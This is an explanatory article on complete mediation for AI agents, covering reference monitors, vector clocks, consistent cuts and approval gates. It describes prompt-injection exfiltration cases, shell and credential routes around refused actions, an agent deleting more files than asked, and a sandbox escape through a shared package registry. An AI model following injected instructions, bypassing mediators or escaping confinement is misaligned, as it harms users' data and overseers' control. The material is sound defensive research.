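# Complete mediation of AI agents' actions in distributed systems

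## Reference monitors and the oversight of AI agents

Complete mediation is a computer security requirement. Every action that a program's owners want controlled must be checked before it takes effect, and the program must have no way around the check. The component that decides on each action is called a mediator, and it sits between the program and the things the program can affect. Engineers developed the idea in the early 1970s for computers that many people shared. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses what to do next, because these agents handle files, messages and money with little supervision.

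A small firm might run two agents on separate machines. A planner reads incoming requests and splits them into steps, and a worker carries out the steps the planner sends. Both can read the firm's file store, send mail and pay invoices. The owner wants each of these actions checked before it happens, so that no customer list leaves by mail and no money goes to a stranger's account. With one agent on one machine, the owner would know roughly where to put the check. It is harder to place with two machines, messages between them, and three services that respond to whoever holds the right password. The worker may pay an invoice because the planner told it to, and the planner may have done so because of an outside email, but a record of the payment alone would not show that sequence.

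In *Guardians of the Agents*, Erik Meijer describes an agent with two harmless-looking functions, one that fetches mail and one that sends it. A user asks it to summarize her inbox. In one message, an attacker claims that legal compliance requires an external backup and instructs the agent to send the summary to an outside address without telling her. The agent does so, then gives her a summary that leaves this message out. This attack is called prompt injection. The model follows text supplied as data as if it were an instruction. Meijer points out that a log of the agent's actions would reveal the leak only after the attacker has the mail.

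### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own does not act on the world. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, describes it as a function from a sequence of tokens (small chunks of text) to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects and no lasting state. A program called the harness turns the model into an agent. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, which are operations such as "read this file" or "send this mail". When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent.

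What the tools can reach depends on credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that the file store, the mail server and the payment service accept as proof of authority. A valid credential works the same whoever presents it. Coding agents usually run with the full authority of the person who started them, which Li and colleagues compare to running at "ring 0", the processor mode that operating systems reserve for their own core. Agents can also start sub-agents to do part of a job. In experiments on three command-line agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), Li and colleagues found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions. If the worker's sub-agents did the same, one started to read a single file could also pay invoices.

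An engineer can sometimes prove in advance that a small program will never do a certain thing, because its text is fixed and can be analysed. An agent has no such text. Christodorescu and colleagues describe it as in effect writing many programs on the fly, based on the user's request and whatever it reads along the way. Sampling adds chance, so the same prompt can lead to different actions, and "we trained it never to do X" holds only with some probability that depends on the input. Some methods can prove properties of neural networks for every input in some domain, for example that small amounts of noise cannot change a classifier's answer. Agents are substantially harder, Christodorescu and colleagues explain, because their tools return material that the developer does not control, that material feeds into later decisions, and much of the interface is ordinary language. Testing cannot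 replace such proofs, because an evaluation can demonstrate harmful behaviour but cannot guarantee its absence, as Meijer notes by adapting an old remark about software tests.

### Anderson's reference monitor

The US Air Force had a similar problem with human users when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of the panel that studied the problem. The usual defence at the time was a barrier around the machine and everyone cleared to use it. The panel instead assumed a "malicious user" who has a legitimate account and can write and run any program. A barrier does not stop this person, who is already inside it, so the defence has to be in whatever controls the running of programs. An agent that has taken in a stranger's instructions is in much the same position, because it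 is also inside the barrier and holds valid credentials.

Anderson's answer is the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of what is permitted. One can write the list as a matrix, which Anderson takes from Graham and Denning. It has a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the firm, the worker's row might hold "read" under the file store and "pay" under the payment service.

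The validation mechanism must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, since a check is worthless if the program being checked can alter it. It must always be invoked. And it must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured", because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases or that nothing bypasses it. Anderson infers from the second requirement that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

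The report applies this to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read from or write to a device, however, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the register's check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor is counted as the reference monitor, it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify completely. As for tampering, several teams had already broken in. Anderson puts little weight on such exercises as evidence of safety, though, because when a team fails to break in, one can conclude only that the security of the system is unknown.

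Anderson acknowledges that the concept assumes the system knows who each user is, communication lines and premises are secure, and the hardware works. The planner and the worker form a kind of network whose security remained an open problem. Computers in such networks accepted messages from one another on the "questionable basis" that the other machine was secure, and a malicious user in control of one node might compromise the whole network.

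### Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder published eight principles for designing protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer had drawn up a first list of five in 1974, based on his experience with Multics, an early time-sharing system. One of the eight is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is hard when the request is a message from another machine.

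Saltzer and Schroeder also warn about remembered permission checks. Checking takes time, so designers like to save an earlier answer and reuse it. But if someone's authority changes in the meantime, the system must update every saved answer. Suppose the firm's owner withdraws the worker's right to pay a certain supplier at noon. If the worker's machine checks a one o'clock payment against a "yes" it saved that morning, the payment goes through. On a single computer, the designer can clear the old answer at the moment of the change, but when the change is made on another machine, the old answer remains in place until a message about the change arrives.

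Several of the other principles also apply to mediators. "Fail-safe defaults" means that the system refuses anything that no rule permits. A mistake in a list of permissions then tends to show up quickly as a refusal, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. "Economy of mechanism" means keeping the design small and simple, because unwanted access paths don't show up in ordinary use and someone has to look for them line by line. "Least privilege" means giving each program only the permissions its job needs. "Least common mechanism" means treating anything that several users share as a possible channel between them. Saltzer and Schroeder offer all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, because showing that a system prevents all unauthorized use would require showing that its designers had anticipated every threat.

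### Deciding and interposing

The policy is the rule that defines which courses of action are acceptable for the agent. A firm's policy on payments might be "only suppliers on the list, and at most 2,000 euros at a time". Whether a payment is checked against the policy before the money moves is a separate matter, which depends on where the mediator is placed. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which presents a system for coding agents, uses "mediating" for this kind of prior check, which excludes tools that watch events and react afterwards. Its mediator intercepts each system call (a program's request to the core of the operating system) and evaluates it before the core executes it, so a denied operation never takes effect.

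Deciding and interposing can fail independently. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a file tool refused to write a file, but the same write then succeeded through the shell, the general-purpose command line. The refusal was correct but didn't prevent the write, because the check was inside the file tool and the shell could reach the same file without it. Similarly, the firm's mail tool could apply a faultless rule about recipients while the worker bypasses it by connecting directly to the mail server with a credential it found in the file store.

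Much recent work proves properties of the monitor's decisions but assumes that the monitor intercepts every action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) lists complete mediation among seven assumptions that a running system must meet for its theorems to apply. A harness meets this assumption if it checks every tool call before executing the call itself. The theorems also require requests to reach the monitor one at a time in a definite order, which two machines working at once don't guarantee unless the system is designed to enforce it. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for authorization rules, with machine-checked proofs about its decision-making core. It assumes that nobody can modify the monitor or the path by which calls reach the tools.

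These assumptions are reasonable inside one harness with a handful of tools, but far less obviously true of two machines with shells, shared services and stored passwords. Complete mediation concerns when they hold, how anyone could establish that they do, and what a mediator can then enforce. Even a perfectly placed mediator can enforce only some policies, broadly those whose violations occur at a definite moment.

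### The case for enforcement outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforce limits in the system around it. The limits then hold whether a bad action comes from an attacker, an error or a misaligned objective. The paper also points out that attackers repeatedly got past defences built into image-recognition models and have since done the same to language models without much extra effort.

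Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that an action oversteps when it exercises authority that the user did not grant. Training a model to refuse harmful requests works when the harm is in the text, but a command to delete user 7731 is harmless as text. Whether the command is harmful depends on what authority the user granted and where the instruction came from, and the model's output contains neither. They cite a model trained to resist injected instructions that carried out such deletions in 78% of attacks, whereas the version without this training had refused.

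Li and Zhao go further and say that the model never sees *A*. That is usually true in practice, but it need not be, since an owner can write the limits into the prompt. The model still could not serve as its own guard, because injected text would compete with those limits, and Li and colleagues find that rules in a prompt meet none of Anderson's three requirements. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) says that even a perfectly aligned agent will helpfully follow injected instructions that it cannot tell from legitimate ones.

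In 2026, during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI with some of the models' own safeguards off, agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared package registry (a service that supplies software components), bypassed the network restrictions, broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to incomplete mediation. The sandbox restricted direct connections, but the registry, a shared mechanism of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. Sceptics argue that a capable enough agent will break out of whatever confines it, and they can cite this incident. Given this explanation, the incident does not seem to refute containment in general, but it does show that a leading laboratory left an unmediated path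 open in an environment built to confine agents.

The main reservation about this approach is that a rule about actions cannot capture everything an owner means. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks on agents. It marks complete mediation as violated in only three of them, but control of information flow as violated in all eleven. In one of the other eight, instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out inside the name lookup that the network command "ping" performs. Many commands needed a person's approval, but ping was exempt, so the rule allowed the leak even though its designers wanted no secrets to leave.

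Narrower permissions help only in part. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) objects that least privilege limits what an agent can do without verifying that its actions suit the task. It is also unclear how to write a better rule, because an owner's instructions contain words such as "sensitive" and "harmful", whose meaning shifts with context and which formal policy languages cannot express. The open problems Li and Zhao list include how to state *A* for an open-ended task and how an agent should pass it to its sub-agents. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) therefore claims only to constrain an agent's effects, and leaves the agent's alignment unsolved.

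A mediator cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from its policy, as *Agenra* acknowledges, and requirements are easy to leave out. Meijer gives the example of a model that is asked to delete foo.txt and bar.txt but deletes every text file because that takes fewer steps. This satisfies the rule "afterwards, these two files are gone". A second condition, that all other files stay unchanged, catches the mistake if somebody thought to include it. The firm's rule about payments is similarly incomplete, because it doesn't stop the worker from paying one invoice five times.

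## Traces of a distributed execution and what a mediator can see

A payment looks the same whether the worker is paying the invoice for the first time or the second. To stop the second payment, a mediator has to know about the first, so the policy has to describe whole executions as traces. A trace consists of an execution's events and their order, where an event is a single occurrence that a model or record represents.

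When one agent runs on one machine and its harness carries out one tool call at a time, the trace is a sequence, such as fetching the inbox, reading the price list and sending a mail. A policy divides sequences into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The rule "no mail may leave after the confidential file is read" rejects any sequence in which a mail is sent after the read. To enforce this rule, the mediator only has to track whether the file has been read, so it can be a very small security automaton (a state machine that reads the trace one event at a time).

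Whoever records a trace has to choose what counts as an event. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) allows an event to be anything from a single machine instruction to a whole subprogram. For agents, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a preprint on audit trails, counts tool calls, approval decisions, requests to delegate work, and side effects such as a write to a file or a database. It recommends keeping these as ordered chains, because the harm usually lies in a sequence of steps rather than a single step.

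The firm's planner and worker run on two machines, and each machine has its own sequence of events. Timestamps can't always show how to merge the two sequences, because the clocks of two machines never agree exactly. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of agents, therefore treats a timestamp *t* as an interval from *t* − ε to *t* + ε, where ε is the possible error. Suppose that ε is 50 milliseconds and that the worker's mail has a timestamp 60 milliseconds later than the planner's read. The intervals overlap, so the worker may have sent the mail first. If the gap were 120 milliseconds, the intervals would not overlap, and the read would certainly have come first. Clock error can even make a policy decision appear to come after the action that depended on it.

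### Happens-before

Lamport's solution was to define order without using clocks at all. He considers a set of processes, each of which does one thing at a time, and which communicate by messages. Sending a message is an event, and so is receiving one. The happens-before relation, written *a* → *b*, is the smallest relation that obeys three rules:

1. Within one process, every event happens before all the later ones.
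2. The sending of a message happens before its receipt.
3. The relation carries over along chains: *a* → *b* and *b* → *c* together give *a* → *c*.

Happens-before is the smallest such relation, so it orders two events only where the rules require it. Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other, even if they occur at different times. For example, the worker sending an email at nine and the planner reading a file at ten are concurrent if no chain of messages connects the two events. Happens-before is therefore a partial order, meaning that it can leave some pairs of events unordered. The trace of a distributed execution is generally a partial order of this kind, and it is a sequence only when no two events are concurrent.

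Lamport interprets *a* → *b* as meaning that *a* could have affected *b*, not that it did. If the planner reads the file and then sends the worker a message about office hours, the read happens before everything the worker does after receiving it, even though nothing from the file has reached the worker. Gallo (2026) makes the same distinction in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, a preprint on how authority passes along causal paths. A request that caused an effect must lie in the effect's past, but many events in that past had no part in causing it.

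*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) adapts the relation to agents by adding an order for tool calls and their results. A tool call happens before its result, and the result happens before any later event that uses or observes it. If an agent reads some documents and then tries to send an email, the documents come before the email only if the agent observed them before producing the send action. The paper uses this order rather than log order because policy decisions depend on what may have influenced an action, and an entry can appear earlier in a log without having influenced the action.

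The firm's rule is therefore ambiguous. "After the confidential file is read" can mean later in time or causally after the read. If the owner is only concerned about the contents leaking, a mail sent a minute after the read is harmless as long as it comes from a machine that has received no information about the file. But if reading the file starts a legal quiet period in which nobody may write to outsiders, the same mail is a violation.

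### Vector clocks

Lamport also gave each process a counter, which he called a logical clock. A process raises its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message, and the receiver moves its own counter past the value it receives. If *a* → *b*, then *a* has the lower number. The converse fails, because an event numbered 1 on one machine and an event numbered 2 on another may be concurrent.

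The vector clocks of Mattern and Fidge remove this defect by keeping one counter for every process. A process adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches the whole vector to each message. In every position, the receiver takes the larger of its own value and the message's, then adds one to its own counter for the receipt. An event's vector thus gives the number of events from each process in its past, counting the event itself. As a result, *a* → *b* exactly when *a*'s vector is no larger than *b*'s in any position and smaller in at least one.

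### The file and the two mails

Suppose the planner reads the confidential file and then sends the worker a message. The worker sends one mail, receives the planner's message, and sends another mail. Each agent has its own mediator, which records the agent's events with their vector clocks. Each clock lists the planner's counter before the worker's.

| Agent | Event | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|
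| Planner | reads the file | (1,0) |
| Planner | sends the message | (2,0) |
| Worker | sends the first mail | (0,1) |
| Worker | receives the message | (2,2) |
| Worker | sends the second mail | (2,3) |

The receipt has the clock (2,2) because the worker, at (0,1), receives a message carrying (2,0), takes the larger value in each position to get (2,1), and adds one to its own value. The read, at (1,0), happens before the second mail, at (2,3), because the read's clock is no larger in either position. The read and the first mail, at (0,1), are concurrent because each has the larger value in one position. The first mail and the planner's message are also concurrent, but Lamport's single counters would number them 1 and 2, and nobody could tell from those numbers that they are concurrent.

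A linear extension is a sequence of all the events that respects the partial order. Here the read, the sending of the message, its receipt and the second mail form a chain, and the first mail fits anywhere before the receipt. That gives three sequences:

1. first mail, read, message sent, message received, second mail
2. read, first mail, message sent, message received, second mail
3. read, message sent, first mail, message received, second mail

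The first mail follows the read in two of the three sequences, and the second mail follows it in all three. Nothing makes the sequences equally likely, so "two of three" is not a probability. An analyst can safely pick one sequence to study as long as they remember that, in Gallo's terms, the choice adds no causal ancestry. In sequence 2, for example, the read comes before the first mail but could not have influenced it.

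One can also ask what state the whole system might have been in at some moment. A cut takes the events of each process up to some point. It is consistent if, for every event it contains, it also contains every event that happens before it. In the example, the planner has three local states and the worker has four, which makes twelve pairs of local states.

| | Planner has done nothing | Planner has read the file | Planner has sent the message |
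|---|---|---|---|
| **Worker has done nothing** | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| **Worker has sent the first mail** | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| **Worker has received the message** | impossible | impossible | consistent |
| **Worker has sent the second mail** | impossible | impossible | consistent |

Eight of the twelve pairs are consistent cuts. In the other four, the worker has received a message that the planner has not sent. *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates* (Cooper and Marzullo, 1991) gives a test that needs only the vector clocks. A cut is consistent if no process's clock counts more of another process's events than that other process's own clock does. The pair in which the planner has only read the file and the worker has just received the message fails this test, because the planner's clock counts 1 planner event and the worker's counts 2.

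### Possibly and definitely

Cooper and Marzullo define two verdicts for debugging distributed programs, where a monitor cannot know the state of all processes at one instant. "Possibly Φ" means that Φ, a condition on the global state, held at some point in at least one execution consistent with the observations. "Definitely Φ" means that Φ held at some point in every such execution.

The firm's rule is about the order of events, so it must be restated in terms of states before these conditions can be applied. The first mail breaks the rule if the system passes through a state in which the planner has read the file and the worker has not yet sent that mail. In the grid above, an execution is a path from the top left cell to the bottom right one that moves one cell right or down at a time and stays on consistent cells. There are three such paths, one for each sequence. Two of them go through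 a cell in the top row where the planner has already read the file, but the third goes straight down and avoids those cells, so the first mail possibly broke the rule, but not definitely. All three paths go through the cell in which the planner has sent the message, the worker has received it and the second mail is still to come, so the second mail definitely broke the rule.

The algorithms search this grid, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, level by level. A level consists of the consistent cuts with the same total number of events. For "possibly", the monitor stops at the first cut that satisfies Φ. For "definitely", it discards such cuts and continues only from the remaining ones. If a level is then empty, every possible execution must pass through a cut that satisfies Φ.

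Cooper and Marzullo consider "possibly" very useful for debugging. If Φ describes an erroneous state, the mere possibility of Φ almost certainly indicates a bug, even if the state did not occur in this execution. It is less clear which verdict a mediator should act on. A mediator that refuses whatever possibly breaks the rule will stop some mails sent before the read, while one that refuses only what definitely breaks it will let through some sent after the read.

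Both verdicts also concern the past, and Φ may no longer hold by the time the monitor reaches one. Cooper and Marzullo therefore add a third, "currently Φ". Before taking a step that could make Φ false, a process notifies the monitor and waits until the monitor has processed all the messages in transit to it. This takes little computation, but it slows the system down and can change its behavior, for instance where programs rely on timeouts. A mediator has to accept this kind of delay because it must decide before an action takes effect. For cases where a remote monitor might react too late, Cooper and Marzullo suggest wiring a pressure sensor directly to a shut-off valve, so that the sensor closes the valve first and reports afterwards.

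### One gateway for all actions

The uncertainty about the first mail arises because two mediators each see half of the execution. The firm could instead send every file access, mail and payment through one gateway that completes each action before it starts the next. The preprint *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes such a design. A single "meta-agent" accepts or declines the proposals of its sub-agents, and each decision adds exactly one entry to a log from which nothing is ever removed. If the meta-agent declines a proposal, the entry records the invariant (a condition that must always hold) that the proposal would have broken. If it accepts, the entry contains the new state and a proof that all the invariants still hold.

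With such a gateway, the read comes either before or after the first mail, and the gateway can determine which. So "possibly" and "definitely" are equivalent for every rule that concerns only the gateway's own actions. Under the strict reading of the firm's rule, the gateway allows mail until it releases the file, then refuses all mail.

The order in which requests reach a gateway can still differ from the order in which the agents made them. Lamport shows this with a central scheduler. One process sends the scheduler a request and then messages a second process, which sends its own request after receiving the message. The second request may arrive first, although the first one happened before it. At the firm, the planner might ask the gateway to remove a supplier from the list and, without waiting for an answer, tell the worker to pay that supplier. If the worker's payment request arrives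 first, the gateway checks it against the old list. The planner can prevent this by waiting for the gateway's confirmation before it messages the worker. When the planner reads a file, it has to wait anyway, because it cannot pass on the contents until the gateway has returned them.

A more serious gap remains if the agents' messages to each other do not pass through the gateway. Suppose the gateway logs the read, then the first mail, then the second. The two mails look alike in the log because both come after the read, but the worker had heard nothing from the planner before the first and had received its message before the second. An owner who only wants to keep the contents from leaking would like the gateway to allow the first mail and refuse the second, but the gateway cannot tell them apart and has to treat them the same way. Its log also cannot later establish that the worker sent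 the second mail because the planner asked for it.

This information can also be sent with the messages. In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026), also a preprint, every message between agents carries a vector clock and the sender's latest knowledge of certain facts about each agent, which the receiver merges with its own. The clock alone would not be enough, because (2,3) shows that two of the planner's events precede the second mail but not that one of them was the read. With the additional facts, the worker's mediator could refuse the second mail on its own. The method evaluates a rule over an event's causal past, which is the same in every linear extension, so there is no need to compare the sequences. The worker's mediator would let the first mail through, which is right if the rule is about the file's contents but may be wrong if it is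 about time.

### Rebuilding global traces from local ones

If there is no gateway and the rule concerns the state of the whole system, an observer can collect the local traces and work out every global trace that fits them. *Monitoring Distributed Component-Based Systems* (Nazarpour, Falcone and colleagues, 2017) shows how to do this while the system is running. In the systems it covers, several schedulers coordinate the components' joint actions. Its running example has three tanks and two schedulers. One scheduler fills tanks 1 and 2 together and drains tank 1, and the other fills tank 3 and drains tanks 2 and 3 together. Each scheduler sees only the actions it manages and the states of the tanks involved in them.

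Both schedulers use tank 2, and a tank can take part in only one action at a time, so the actions that involve tank 2 have an order. The schedulers send each other no messages, so an observer who ignored the shared tank would see all their actions as concurrent and would reconstruct states that the system can never be in. Nazarpour and colleagues recover the order by attaching a small controller to the tank. The controller keeps the vector clock of the scheduler that last used the tank and passes it on to the next. The firm's file store is a shared component of the same kind, because one agent can read what the other writes there.

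The observer starts from the initial state, with all counters at zero, and builds a lattice of consistent cuts like the grid above. When a report of an action arrives, the observer looks for a cut whose vector is one lower than the action's in the reporting scheduler's position and equal elsewhere. The action could have been the next step from that cut, so the observer adds a new cut there. Where two concurrent actions branch off from the same cut, it also adds the cut that contains both. A report that arrives too early waits in a queue. If the firm's observer received the report of the second mail, at (2,3), before the report of the message's receipt, at (2,2), it would keep the mail report in the queue until the other report arrived.

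Nazarpour and colleagues prove that delays in reports reaching the observer do not affect the finished lattice, provided that each scheduler's reports arrive in the order they were sent. They also prove that every path through the lattice agrees with each scheduler's local trace, and that every global trace compatible with the local ones appears as exactly one path. The added controllers leave the system's behaviour unchanged, and the observer is passive, so it cannot prevent any action.

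The observer evaluates a rule along the paths in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences with operators such as "always" and "until". In one run, the schedulers fill tanks 1 and 2, fill tank 3, and then drain tanks 2 and 3. Three global traces fit the reports, because the two filling steps can happen in either order or at the same time, which Nazarpour and colleagues count as a separate case. The rule "tank 3 is always empty or tank 1 is full" fails only on the trace in which tank 3 fills first. The observer therefore finds one violation and two traces that are acceptable so far, which in Cooper and Marzullo's terms is a "possibly".

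The number of candidate sequences grows very fast. In the file-and-mail example, the single message between the agents reduces the number of sequences from ten to three. Two agents with ten events each and no messages between them already allow 184,756 sequences, and five such agents allow about 5 × 10³¹. There are far fewer cuts (121 for the two agents and 161,051 for the five) because many sequences pass through the same ones, so the algorithms work on cuts. Their running time is proportional to the number of cuts, but Cooper and Marzullo point out that this number can itself grow as *k*ⁿ for *n* processes with up to *k* events each.

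Several methods keep the search manageable. Cooper and Marzullo have processes report only the events that could change the condition. They also propose that a process send empty messages to all the others at such events, because the added ordering rules out some cuts. Stoller, Unnikrishnan and Liu, in *Efficient Detection of Global Properties in Distributed Systems Using Partial-Order Methods*, apply a technique from program verification that avoids exploring orderings that differ only in irrelevant ways. *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* reports that, under reasonable assumptions, detection is more efficient with approximately synchronized clocks than with happens-before alone. Nazarpour and colleagues delete a cut as soon as later events make it impossible to extend. They report that the size of their lattice then did not depend on the number of events received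 in tests on models, including a robot's control module with 34 components and three schedulers. The search may be harder for language-model agents that exchange few messages and run for days, because messages limit the number of orderings.

### What a record must contain

Gallo states two conditions under which a record is complete enough to attribute effects to requests. Every protected effect within the scope of the claim must appear as an event, and every request that caused such an effect must appear among its ancestors. The record may leave out intermediate steps as long as the connections it draws across them are true. The firm therefore has to record the order of each agent's events and match each message sent with its receipt and each tool call with its result. It also has to record which results an agent had seen when it acted, and who read or wrote what in the shared store. *Agent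 Flight Recorder* adds the circumstances in which an action went ahead: the policy the framework checked, the person the system consulted and the environment in which the command ran.

Records kept inside a system cannot show connections made outside it. Lamport gives the example of someone who enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city to have them enter a second request there. The second request may receive a lower timestamp than the first, because the system has no record of the call. Agents can likewise communicate through channels that the mediators do not record, as the agents at OpenAI did through a package registry.

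The caller can supply the missing information by hand, passing on the timestamp of the first request so that the friend can ask for a later one. The alternative is to use physical clocks that agree closely enough. Lamport's anomaly cannot occur if ε/(1 − κ) ≤ μ, where ε is the largest difference between two clocks, κ is the largest error in their rate, and μ is a lower bound on the time any message takes, including a telephone call. Lamport also proves that the clocks agree to within about *d*(2κτ + ξ) if each line carries a message at least every τ seconds, with an unpredictable delay below ξ, and no two processes are more than *d* lines apart. For two machines with ordinary crystal clocks (κ of about 10⁻⁶), a message every ten seconds and an unpredictable delay of half a millisecond, that is 0.52 milliseconds, which is close enough if every message takes at least one millisecond. The clocks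 then show which event came first, but not whether anything passed from one to the other.

Vector clocks make some omissions visible. If the worker's record contains events at (0,1) and (2,3) and nothing in between, one event is missing. But an event that no counter registered leaves no gap, and neither does the loss of an agent's last few events.

How much an omission matters depends on what is missing and on what the rule means. Suppose the mediators recorded the read and both mails but not the message. The read is then concurrent with both mails, and three sequences are possible, with the read first, in the middle or last. The second mail follows the read in only two of them, so a definite violation has become a possible one. Under the strict reading of the rule, missing connections can do no more harm than this. The observer considers too many sequences, but the true candidates are still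 among them, so if it finds a violation in all of them or in none of them, that result is correct. If the read itself is missing, every sequence looks acceptable, and the observer clears an execution that broke the rule. A rule that requires an earlier event, such as an approval before each payment, can lead to the opposite error, because a lost approval makes a proper payment look like a violation.

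Losing the message does more damage if the owner is concerned about the file's contents. The second mail then appears concurrent with the read, so an auditor who trusts the record will conclude that nothing from the file could have reached that mail, even if the planner's message contained the whole file.

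## What complete mediation means

A full record of a payment still leaves open whether anything could have stopped it. To settle that, the trace has to include the mediator's decisions as events of their own. A trace then satisfies complete mediation under two conditions:

1. For every protected effect there is an earlier decision, in the happens-before order, that allows exactly that effect.
2. No effect occurs that the mediator has refused, unless the mediator has since allowed it.

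In symbols, every protected effect *e* must have an allowing decision *d* with *d* → *e*. If a refusal *r* of the same effect satisfies *r* → *e*, it must also satisfy *r* → *d*. A system has complete mediation if every trace it can produce meets both conditions, whatever its agents attempt.

"Earlier" here means causally earlier, not earlier by the clock. Suppose the worker asks the mediator to approve a payment but, without waiting for the answer, pays with a password it found in the file store. The mediator approves the payment, and the money moves a second later. A refusal would not have stopped it. Because no message carried the decision to the payment, the two events are concurrent and the trace fails the first condition.

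"Exactly that effect" means permission for one payment covers only one payment. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a mediator that issues a signed decision containing a hash (a short fingerprint) of the action. The program that carries out actions rejects any request without a matching decision. In Fatmi's own test on a single machine, a million duplicate requests from 64 parallel workers caused no double execution. The hash alone cannot distinguish an accidental repeat from a second payment the owner wants, so the firm's requests would also need an invoice number.

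### The three demands

Under this definition, every protected effect has to appear as an event, the attempt to cause it has to reach the mediator before the effect occurs, and the mediator's decision has to determine what happens next.

If the model of the system has no event for an effect, the condition holds trivially for that effect. For example, if a firm did not consider that name lookups can send data, it would find no protected effect in a trace of a run where its keys leaked through one. The model therefore needs an event for every effect the firm wants to protect against, and at least one proof about agents takes this as a premise, called the Effect Observability Assumption. Reads need events too because, as *ZeroGate* (2026) points out, obtaining information can itself disclose data or call a service with hidden effects.

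Even when the model includes an event for an effect, the effect can still occur by a route that bypasses the mediator. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to grant read access to a code repository. The graphical dialog for granting access has a guard, but the agent can bypass it with an equivalent command that reaches the same stored data through an unregistered handler. One way to close such routes is to withhold the necessary credentials from the agent.

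It is harder to tell whether a decision governs the effect, because a trace can show every approval preceding its effect even if the system would have gone ahead anyway. The test is to change only the decision. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, did this with public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating business processes. They ran each workflow once with "Approve" and once with "Reject", replacing the services it called with stand-ins. Of 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, four carried out the protected effect after "Reject". One sent a customer reply, one queued a video and one published a social media post, all without checking the answer. The fourth took its rejection branch but then wrote "Approved" in the status field.

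All four workflows contained an approval step, so they passed a check for the presence of a gate. Their "Approve" runs also showed no fault, which is why complete mediation has to be a condition on all the traces a system can produce. Deng and colleagues chose workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so four in 59 is not an estimate of how common the fault is.

### Logging, sampling, enforcement and policy

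A log written after the fact can record every effect, and even every decision, without any of those decisions having been able to prevent an effect. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) write in *Guarded Commits* that most workflow systems store a human approval as a click in the interface or an audit entry, so nothing checks at the moment of action that every risky path reached an approval gate. In their design, the component that performs the external action holds the credentials and first compares the approval with the material reviewed, the policy version and the path the workflow took. They have tested the idea on reconstructed traces and synthetic plans, not in live use. Zhu and Wang note that even a signed decision record does not establish that the effect took place as described or that no other route existed.

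Sampling does not meet the definition, however large the sample. Fatmi measures "coverage" as one minus the share of execution attempts observed to run without a valid decision, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation, attributing the rest to faults and malformed requests that the test itself introduced. This is a very good average, but an attacker does not pick actions at random and needs only one route that works. The figure also depends on what the test could observe, so bypasses through a route that nobody instrumented would not lower it.

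*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes mediation, which is being present when the agent acts, from enforcement, which is intervening. The mediator is present at seven points in the agent's loop, from forming a plan to sealing the audit record. At each point it can pause the agent, refer the decision to someone else, narrow the agent's permissions, or rewrite, defer or roll back the action. It usually does none of these, but its presence still matters because later decisions, such as refusing to send an email after the agent has read confidential data, depend on what it observed.

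A mediator that rarely intervenes can therefore satisfy complete mediation, provided it could have intervened on every action. Tallam's architecture is looser than the definition because it lets some checks on low-stakes actions finish after the action has taken effect, and rolls the action back if they fail. Tallam concedes that some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed, and requires explicit authorization for them. Tallam also states that there is no point at which the mediator is absent. This claim covers points in the agent's loop but not what a tool does once it is running, and Tallam argues for it from the structure of the design, without a formal proof.

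Finally, a system can have complete mediation and still have a bad policy. A mediator satisfies the definition even if it allows everything or refuses everything. Deng and colleagues therefore measure separately whether approved work gets done. Across three language models, agents left seven of 300 approved tasks unfinished and carried out none of the refused ones. In the agent framework CrewAI, half of 672 approved effects never happened because the scheduler did not resume the approved step after a pause. A business would consider this a serious fault, but it does not violate complete mediation.

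### An approval that the owner has withdrawn

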